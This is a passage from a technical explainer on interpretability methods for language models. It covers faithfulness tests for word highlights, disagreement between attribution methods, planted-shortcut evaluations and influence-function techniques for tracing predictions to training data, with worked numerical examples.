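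With this correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over five datasets. On Llama they got 0.427, while the other methods got 0.459 to 0.505. No method was clearly best on both models. On Soft-NC, random scores still beat attention and two perturbation methods on Llama. Most methods did better than random only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the highlights were poor or because the models needed more context to do the task.

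They also introduced Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and had the best average Soft-NC on both models. I would be cautious about this result because the method's lead on Llama depends on a single dataset.

Without BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, attention would score 0.567 on average and Grad-ELLM 0.550. Huang and Chan also used the same metrics to help choose how many of the network's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. The correction to the tests seems more valuable than the new method.

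### Answers the model already knows

Even a fair deletion test has trouble with facts that the model learned in training. Suppose a document in the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France, and the user asks for the capital. Without that sentence, the model still answers "Paris" with almost the same probability, so the sentence scores close to 0. The same problem arises when two sentences in the prompt state the same fact, but here one copy is in the model's parameters, and masking the prompt can't remove it.

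Rezaee and colleagues had this problem with their biographies, although they had told the models to use only the listed facts. When Llama received only the facts that their method had selected, the new text scored 0.620 for implying the original sentence. When it received only the other facts, the score was still 0.512. They attribute this to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory.

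Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat low scores as informative, since a statement that comes from training should not be attributed to any source in the prompt. This is right if the score is meant to show whether the model needed the source. But a low score doesn't show that the model didn't use the source, because it may have taken the answer from there even if it could also have produced it from training. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the document would show whether the model follows the text when it conflicts with training, but not which of them the model relied on when they agreed. Finding where the model learned the fact requires a search of its training data.

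## Do different word highlights agree, and do they find the words the model used?

In the two-word model, "good" scored 1 with gradient times input and −0.5 with integrated gradients, because the two methods define importance differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, many such conflicts come from choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline input or what it means for a word to be missing, and the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed. Researchers can still measure how much the methods disagree on real text and whether any of them finds words that a model has been shown to use.

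### How much do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

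Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The first four look only at the k highest-scoring features, which for text are words:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k words that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same sign in both.
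- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of words, and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of word pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

For text, they trained an LSTM to classify sentences from news articles in the AG News dataset into four topics, including sports and business. They explained its predictions with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. For example, the plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61.

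Two methods can highlight the same words and still have a rank agreement below 0.1. If both list the same 11 words, but one list has the last word moved to the front, every word changes position and the rank agreement is 0. Two random rankings of 44 words would have an average rank agreement of 0.02 and an average feature agreement of 0.25. A feature agreement of 0.61 is therefore a substantial overlap, although about four of the 11 highlighted words differ.

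Which methods agree depends partly on how they are defined. On COMPAS, a table of data about criminal defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both measure how sensitive the prediction is to each feature, while the other two estimate how much each feature contributed to it.

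### Which explanation do people believe?

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on the COMPAS data. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

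Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the disagreements. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Choosing the explanation that best matches one's intuition favors plausible highlights, whether or not they mark the words the model used. This is a particularly bad way to find shortcuts, because a developer needs to know when the model relies on words that should not matter.

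Methods that agree can still be wrong, because they can share an error. Word deletion and gradient times input, for example, both count the interaction in "not good" twice. One can also train a model so that the methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks on tabular data with a penalty for differences between the scores from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. On housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%.

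The penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on one of the other datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that it makes networks behave more like linear models, for which many of the methods have the same definition. They acknowledge that agreement between methods does not by itself make a model more interpretable.

### Scoring highlights by deleting words

To test whether highlights are correct, researchers most often delete the highlighted words and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two widely used scores of this kind in 2020. If c is the predicted label and R is the set of the k highest-scoring words in a text x, then:

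comprehensiveness = p(c | x) − p(c | x without R)

sufficiency = p(c | x) − p(c | R alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone preserve most of its confidence. (The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the words are sufficient.) According to *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), a good k is hard to choose, and scores for different k are not comparable across datasets. Researchers usually address this by averaging over several values of k.

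Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, averaged over every k from zero to the full length of the text. They explained the predictions of RoBERTa on short film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Word deletion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
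| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

The direct search in the last row looks for the word ranking with the best difference between the two scores. It builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the most promising partial rankings. Its simplest version took 0.38 seconds, against 4.75 for LIME, and beat LIME on both scores. Zhou and Shah therefore ask why anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of a good explanation would use another method, and they recommend the search.

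The scores are also arguably circular. They reward a method for predicting what happens when words are removed, and LIME and SHAP compute their scores from many texts with words removed. The plain gradient describes very small changes to the full text, so it is at a disadvantage even if it describes those changes perfectly. Two other tests are more obviously circular. One checks whether deleting the top word changes the label, and the other correlates the word scores with the effects of deleting each word separately. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat word deletion on either test. Word deletion gets a perfect 1.000 on the second because the test compares it with itself.

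A test seems to favour the methods whose perturbations most resemble its own. Word deletion did worse than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness, even though that test also deletes words. Comprehensiveness removes several words at once, while word deletion tries only one at a time.

The two scores can also conflict with each other. Take the earlier classifier that adds 2 to the score for "negative" if a review contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and suppose that "slow" adds another 0.5. A review with all three words then gets a probability of 0.92. If an explanation may highlight only one word, the results are:

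| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| "slow" | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Comprehensiveness prefers "slow", because "dreadful" makes up for the loss of "awful". Sufficiency prefers "awful", which can carry the prediction almost alone. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three criteria: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity uses the word scores φ to predict the effect of a random change I to the input, and averages the squared error:

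infidelity = E[ (φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here, s is the model's score for the predicted label. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by how the explanation will be used, rather than treated as a neutral technical decision. For example, an American lender has a legal duty to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Comprehensiveness seems to suit an applicant who wants to know what tipped the decision, while sufficiency suits someone who wants to know what would have been enough for it.

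*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) also found that tests of faithfulness conflict. But the deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, were the best at scoring relatively faithful explanations above random ones, and they needed fewer runs of the model. This makes them useful for rejecting a worthless explanation, though not much help in choosing between LIME and a gradient when both are clearly better than random.

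### Planting words that the model has to use

A less circular test needs a model whose important words we know without asking any explanation method. Bastings and colleagues create one by planting a shortcut in the training data:

1. Choose a shortcut. In the simplest kind, one of two invented tokens reveals the label. In the second kind, the token counts only if another "context" token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.
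2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy according to the shortcut, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get almost every label right, and the second should do no better than chance.
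5. Compute word highlights for the first model and check whether the planted tokens come first.

They did this with BERT and an LSTM on three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. Each dataset had three shortcuts, making nine tests per model. The models trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the planted texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%. The rest of the text gives no information about the label, so the models trained on mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

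This check is weaker for the context token. Every text in the planted test set contains it, so a model that didn't use it would also score 100%. Training discourages this shortcut, however, because the training data include ordinary texts that contain only one of the two tokens and keep their original label.

The main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words. Below are the lowest and highest precision in the nine tests, with a simple average in brackets:

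| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 (0.98) | 0.37–1.00 (0.61) |
| Gradient, mean | 0.38–0.45 (0.42) | 0.20–0.60 (0.35) |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 (0.44) | 0.35–1.00 (0.82) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 (0.44) | 0.67–1.00 (0.88) |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.47–0.99 (0.65) | 0.71–1.00 (0.84) |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 (0.83) | 0.66–1.00 (0.85) |

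The gradient methods here use the logit. The special token is a mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 copies of each text and replaces missing words with the unknown-word token. Random scores on the LSTM never exceeded a precision of 0.10, so even the weak results are far better than chance.

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found the planted tokens almost every time, although it ranked above only random scores in Zhou and Shah's comparison on the very similar RoBERTa. It is also the simplest method in the table, with no baseline and no property like completeness. On the LSTM, it often found only one of two tokens, and gradient times input did much better. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, may make its gradients less noisy.

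Success on an easy shortcut didn't guarantee success on a harder one. With the LSTM and full film reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for a single planted token and 0.35 for a context token. The method could also fail badly. On BERT, it ranked the single planted token first in 59% of full reviews, but the token's average rank was 106, much further down than a user would read.

### Small settings with large effects

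The first two rows of the table use the same derivatives, but taking the mean lets positive and negative ones cancel, which lowers the average precision on BERT from 0.98 to 0.42. The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm.

The best baseline for integrated gradients varied from test to test. On single sentences with one planted token, precision for BERT was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.79 with padding tokens, which normally fill the space after a short text. When the order of two tokens determined the label, the same three baselines gave 0.31, 0.71 and 0.14. Padding went from best to worst although the model design and the source of the sentences were the same. Precision also depended on the choice of output. On toxic comments with one planted token and a mask baseline, it was 0.69 for the logit and 0.27 for the probability. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely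 made a difference.

On the same toxic comments, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. Its precision also depended on how it removed words. For single sentences with a context token, LIME reached 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but only 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted the words. Bastings and colleagues think this is because BERT's training data for the task contained the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

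A paper that reports results for "integrated gradients" or "the gradient" without these details therefore omits important information. For the same reason, rejecting a method after testing only one version is risky.

### Are planted tokens too easy?

Relying on an invented token that always determines the label is much simpler than most reasoning about text. A model that recognizes sarcasm, for example, may combine a dozen words, none of which alone explains its prediction. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that highlights don't show a model's logic or how words interact. They also report only one training run for each model, using English texts with two labels.

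But some real shortcuts look like the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 alone doesn't make a review negative, so this shortcut depends on context and order too. The test with planted shortcuts is a good guide for a developer who suspects such a pattern, but it would be a mistake to extend its ranking of methods to every kind of explanation.

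Zhou and Shah's own planted test gives another reason for caution, because the methods' precision varied with how the words were planted. They relabelled film reviews at random, changed the texts to match the new labels, and trained RoBERTa on the result. When they inserted a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" in every review, the L2 gradient had a precision of 0.91, and LIME and word deletion had 1.00. When they inserted a word only in reviews with the positive label, the gradient's precision fell to 0.51, while the other two stayed at 1.00. In a third version, common words depended on the label, for instance "a" for one label and "the" for the other. SHAP had the highest precision in that version, 0.65, and word deletion had 0.40.

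The L2 gradient's success on BERT did not carry over to a similar model with slightly different shortcuts. The direct search, which had the best deletion scores by design, was the sole winner in only one of the six variants Zhou and Shah tried. This suggests that a good deletion score is not a reliable sign that a method finds the words a model has learned to use.

They also note a limit that no choice of settings can remove. If only positive reviews contain a planted word, the model can use the word's absence as a sign that a review is negative. Word highlights can't show this because the word isn't in the review to be highlighted.

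### What scores that add up cannot tell

Some limits follow from mathematics. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. They are also linear, in the sense that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, such scores cannot predict how the model responds when a feature changes near the input any better than random guessing.

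A single input number is enough to see why. Consider two models:

F(x) = x  and  G(x) = 4x − 3x²

F and G both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with 0 as the baseline, completeness requires the score of x to be 1 in both models. But the plain gradient at x = 1 is 1 for F and −2 for G, which reveals a difference that the score misses: a small increase in x raises the output of F and lowers that of G.

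The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients fail on most predictions. It also applies only to inputs that can take many values, such as the numbers in an embedding, and not to a word that is either present or absent. Even for such a word, a complete score can mislead anyone who reads it as the effect of deleting the word. The Shapley value of "good" in "not good" is −0.5, which suggests that deleting "good" would raise the score for "negative", but deleting it lowers that score by 1.

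Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, a user who wants to know whether the prediction would still be negative with "wonderful" in place of "wooden" can swap the words and check. This is good advice for short texts and specific suspicions, but it helps less when nobody knows which words to suspect, which is often why people want highlights.

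*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, claims that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable. Suppose that "awful" and "dreadful" nearly always occur together in the training data. One model may learn to rely on the first word and another, equally accurate model on the second. If retraining switches the model from one word to the other, a faithful ranking has to change too. This is a serious problem for claims about which words matter in general, but the change may be correct when the goal is to explain one prediction of one fixed model.

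There are also deliberate failures: according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, an adversary can produce arbitrary highlights while hardly changing the prediction.

### Must the model be trained for its explanations?

These problems persist in newer and larger models. Walker and Ewetz judged highlights for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by removing parts of the prompt, so their evaluation may also be circular. In Huang and Chan's corrected tests on Llama and Mistral, no method was clearly best. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that SHAP's rankings of features inside the network also disagreed with the measured effects of editing those features.

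In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues argued that explaining an ordinary model after training is the wrong approach. They work at Guide Labs, the company that developed Steerling-8B, so they have an interest in the conclusion. In their view, a faithful explanation must meet two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

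The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on changes of the same kind. Gradients fail the first condition if the model's output curves too much between the original text and the altered one. Perturbation methods fail the second if the model was never trained on texts with gaps. Madsen and colleagues conclude that developers should train a model on the same masked inputs they will later use to explain it.

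LIME's results on BERT support the argument about validity, since LIME worked better with a replacement token that the model had seen while learning the task. But the L2 gradient found nearly all the planted tokens in a BERT that had not been trained to be explained, so useful highlights do not require special training. Madsen and colleagues could reply that ordinary training does not guarantee useful highlights, and the same gradient's poor results on the LSTM support this point.

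Even when every shortened text is a valid input, the scores for deleting words one at a time may not add up to the effect of deleting them together. The two-word model has a well-defined score for every shortened text, but its deletion scores for "not" and "good" add up to 4, while removing both words lowers the model's score by only 1. A model trained on masked text can have the same kind of interaction between words. Its developers can restrict their claim to the removal of single tokens, where deletion scores are correct by definition, but a user who sees five highlighted words will probably want to know their combined effect.

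## How do influence functions trace a prediction to training examples?

Even perfect word highlights wouldn't show how a classifier came to treat "wooden" as a sign of a negative review. It learned this from its training data, and the most direct way to find the responsible examples is to retrain the model without each training example in turn (leave-one-out retraining). Ranking n examples this way takes n training runs, so if one run takes an hour, 10,000 reviews take more than a year. For a large language model, even one extra run is usually too expensive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) puts the cost of pretraining in the millions of dollars.

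Influence functions estimate the outcome of all these runs from a single trained model. Koh and Liang calculate how the trained parameters would change if one example had very slightly more weight in training. They then extrapolate from this derivative to estimate the parameters without that example.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

Write R(θ) for the average training loss and θ̂ for the parameters that minimize it. Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε:

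θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each of the n examples has a weight of 1/n in R, so ε = −1/n removes z. The effect on a prediction follows in four steps:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.
2. For a small ε, the new parameters differ from the old ones by a small amount Δ. Approximating the gradients by straight lines gives ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, and a term with the product of ε and Δ is small enough to ignore.
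3. Since θ̂ minimizes R, ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
4. By the chain rule, moving the parameters by Δ changes the loss on a test input by about ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · Δ.

Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The product without the factor 1/n is the influence score of z. If it is positive, removing z would raise the loss, so z supports the answer whose loss we computed. Koh and Liang's scores have the opposite sign because they report the effect of adding weight to z, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses positive scores for support, as we do here. The 2020 paper computes the loss for the label the model predicted, which is the right choice for explaining a prediction, as it is with word highlights.

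### An example with four ratings

Suppose a model predicts the same rating, θ, for every film, and θ is its only parameter. Its training data are four ratings, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its loss on a rating y is half the squared error, ½(θ − y)². The training loss is lowest at the mean, so the trained model predicts 3. Its loss on a test review with a rating of 4 is ½(3 − 4)² = 0.5, and we want to know how each training rating affects that loss.

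The gradient of the loss is θ − y, which is −1 for the test review and −3 for the training rating of 6. The second derivative is 1 for every rating, so H is 1. The influence score of the 6 is therefore (−1) × 1 × (−3) = 3. Removing the 6 should lower the prediction by 0.75, from 3 to 2.25, and raise the test loss by 3/4 = 0.75. But when we retrain on 1, 2 and 3, the prediction falls by 1, to 2, and the test loss rises by 1.5, to 2.

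| Rating removed | Influence score | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the one for the 6 is only half the true value. Part of the gap comes from H, which describes all four ratings. Removing the 6 leaves only three, so the mean moves by 3/3 instead of 3/4. The rest comes from the curve of the test loss. When the prediction moves by −1, a linear estimate of the rise in loss is 1, but the squared error rises by 1.5.

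Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. If the 6 were one of 1,000 ratings with a mean of 3, the estimated rise in the loss would be 0.003 and the true rise 0.0030075, a difference of 0.25%. The estimate is the same size for adding an example as for removing one. With the four ratings, the estimated change in the mean is 0.75 either way, but adding a second 6 moves the mean by 0.6 and removing the only 6 moves it by 1.

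The four scores add up to 0 because the gradients of the training examples cancel at the minimum. The rating of 3 is part of the mean but scores 0 because the other three ratings also average 3. A score near 0 therefore shows that training without the example would have produced much the same model, not that the example went unused.

### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang assume that the training loss has second derivatives, that it is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and that training reached that point. The rating example meets these conditions, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually don't. A network's loss can be flat in some directions, so that H has no inverse, or curve downwards in others. Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and then ∇R(θ̂) in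 the third step isn't zero.

The change in weight also has to be small, which is plausible for one review out of 100,000 but less so for a tenth of the data. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of a large group, such as all the patients from one hospital. Researchers therefore have to retrain a given network to check whether the scores are accurate for it.

### What does damping change?

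The usual remedy for a flat or downward-curving loss is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. A large enough λ makes all the curvatures positive, so the inverse exists. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small image classifier that had not finished training.

Damping can also change which examples rank highest. Take a model with two parameters, where the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The test input has the gradient (1, 1), training example A has (1, 0) and training example B has (0, 0.1). Their influence scores are:

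| Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 1 | 10 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gradients only, without the Hessian | 1 | 0.1 |

Without damping, B ranks far above A. B's gradient is small, but the rest of the data barely constrain the second parameter, so even a small gradient moves it a long way. Damping limits this movement, and a large λ gives the same ranking as ignoring the curvature. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. A paper that reports influence scores should state this setting, just as one that uses integrated gradients should state the baseline.

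Damped scores also answer a slightly different question. Grosse and colleagues combine damping with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. The resulting scores describe how the parameters would respond if one minimized

(1/n) Σ D(outputs with θ, outputs with θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θˢ|²

Here θˢ are the parameters at the point where training stopped, and D measures how far the outputs on the training examples have moved. In words, we adjust the finished model to fit z slightly better or worse while keeping its outputs and parameters close to what they are now. This adjustment is well defined even for a network that never reached a minimum, but it isn't the same as retraining from scratch without z. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganizations during training, such as when a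 complex new circuit forms in the network.

### LiSSA: solving for one prediction at a time

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody can compute H⁻¹ directly. But influence functions need only the product of H⁻¹ with one gradient. Koh and Liang first compute s = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test) for the prediction they want to explain, and then take the dot product of s with the gradient of each training example.

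They compute s with LiSSA, an algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues had developed for optimization. It rests on a series that holds for any number h between 0 and 1:

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

The same series works for the Hessian once the loss has been scaled down so that no curvature exceeds 1. Starting from r₀ = v, where v is the test gradient, LiSSA repeats

r_j = v + (I − H) r_{j−1}

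until r settles at H⁻¹v. Each step needs only the product of H with a list of numbers. Software can compute this product without building H, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. To save more time, LiSSA estimates H at each step from one random training example or a small batch.

LiSSA doesn't simplify the Hessian, so its errors come from random sampling and from stopping too early. The number of steps it needs depends on the directions in which the loss is flattest. With a curvature of 0.5, six steps bring the sum within 1% of the right value, but with a curvature of 0.01 it takes about 460. For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps and averaged over ten repeats. Each new prediction requires repeating the whole calculation.

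### Gradient similarity and TracIn: leaving out the curvature

The approach that needs the least compute drops the Hessian and scores each training example z by the dot product ∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z). One more training step on z would move the parameters by −η ∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so it would lower the test loss by about η times this score.

By the end of training, the model may fit an example so well that the example's gradient is close to zero, even if the model learned a lot from it earlier. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore adds up the dot products at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It still doesn't account for how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one.

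Koh and Liang show the effect of omitting the Hessian with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Using gradients alone, every training image of a 7 looked helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. The Hessian accounts for how much a parameter change in each direction would raise the loss on the other training examples, while a dot product of gradients treats all directions alike.

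### K-FAC and EK-FAC: a simpler Hessian

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps an approximate Hessian that is easy to invert. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own smaller table. Consider a layer that turns M inputs a into P outputs. At one token, the derivative of the loss for the weight between input j and output i is s_i a_j, where s_i is the derivative for that output. The exact table would need the average of

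s_i a_j s_k a_l

for every pair of weights. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output derivatives vary independently, and replaces this with the average of a_j a_l times the average of s_i s_k. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, one table of 16 trillion numbers becomes two with 1 million and 16 million.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, takes the main directions of curvature from K-FAC's tables but measures the curvature along each direction separately. For the layer above, this gives 4 million values, and damping adds λ to each. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to transformers, but only to their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers as fixed, so they probably missed any influence that passes through those layers.

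Unlike LiSSA's calculation, the EK-FAC fit can be reused for every later prediction. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), fitting took 1.17 hours for a tiny language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters, and scoring then took 3.6 seconds. Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the directions with the strongest curvature, needed about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples and gave poor estimates.

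Because the approximation handles each layer separately, a score splits into one part per layer. It also splits into one part per token of the training text, because the gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues use the per-token parts to highlight the influential phrase in a long passage. These highlights need careful reading, because the gradient at one token also depends on the tokens around it, and because the highlight falls on the token before the one the model was learning to predict. If "George" matters in "President George Washington", the highlighted word is "President".

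### Searching billions of tokens

Even if the Hessian required no compute, each candidate example would still need a gradient. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every prediction. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to solve this problem.

One way to reduce computation was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF and compute influence scores only for the 10,000 best matches. TF-IDF is a standard search technique that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The filter takes little compute, but it can't find training texts that express a similar idea in different words, and those may be the most interesting ones.

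The other method handles many predictions in one search. It computes the gradient of each training sequence once and compares it with the gradients of dozens of predictions. To fit the predictions' gradients in memory, it stores each one, layer by layer, as the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million, and it hardly changed the scores. However, explaining another prediction later requires a new search.

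Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed this last limitation by compressing the training gradients instead. Their method, TrackStar, turns the gradient of any text z into a short list of numbers:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

It works as follows:

1. Divide each derivative by √V, its typical size during training, which the optimizer has already estimated. This keeps a few parameters with very large derivatives from dominating the score.
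2. Multiply by a random matrix P, which reduces billions of derivatives to 65,536 numbers and approximately preserves their dot products.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R records how the compressed gradients vary together and stands in for the Hessian. Both texts go through this step, so their dot product contains R⁻¹.
4. Scale the result to length 1 and take the dot product with the test prompt's list.

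R comes mostly from the gradients of the test prompts and only slightly from the training data. This reduces the weight of what all the prompts share, such as the template "… is located in the following country". Without this adjustment, TrackStar tends to find texts that resemble the template rather than the fact. The last step includes scaling because long, irrelevant passages often have large gradients. With this scaling, a TrackStar score can rank examples but no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

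The compressed gradients of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage, which is on the order of a hundred times the size of the text. Once these gradients are stored, tracing a new prediction requires computing one gradient and comparing it with each stored one.

### Following the training run

All the methods so far, apart from TracIn, look only at the finished model. They can't tell whether it saw an example in the first hour of training or the last. Other methods follow the run itself. Suppose that training takes T steps and we leave z out of step t. The model then misses a movement of −η_t ∇L(z, θ_t), so right after that step its parameters differ by η_t ∇L(z, θ_t). Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the estimated change in the final test loss as

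η_t ∇L(z_test, θ_T)ᵀ [ Π_k (I − η_k H_k) ] ∇L(z, θ_t)

where k runs over the later steps and H_k is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Each later step multiplies the difference by I − η_k H_k. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, this factor is 0.9, so less than 1% of the difference remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains. An early example can therefore still matter at the end if it moved the model in a direction that later examples hardly affected.

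If training continues for a long time near a minimum and uses z at every step, the contributions add up to H⁻¹ ∇L(z) by the same series that LiSSA uses, so the classic influence function is a special case.

Multiplying thousands of these factors takes a lot of computation for a large model. SOURCE, published by Bae and colleagues in 2024, shortens the calculation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. The formula above also describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a version that carries the change through these averages too, and it came closer to the results of retraining in all their tests, the largest of which used a Llama model with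 1 billion parameters.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, introduced, avoids approximating the derivative at all. It gives every training example a weight w_i, normally 1, and treats the whole training run as one long function from the weights to the test loss f(w). It then computes the exact gradient of this function by applying the chain rule backwards from the last training step to the first. Removing a set of examples S changes the test loss by approximately

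−Σ_{i in S} ∂f/∂w_i

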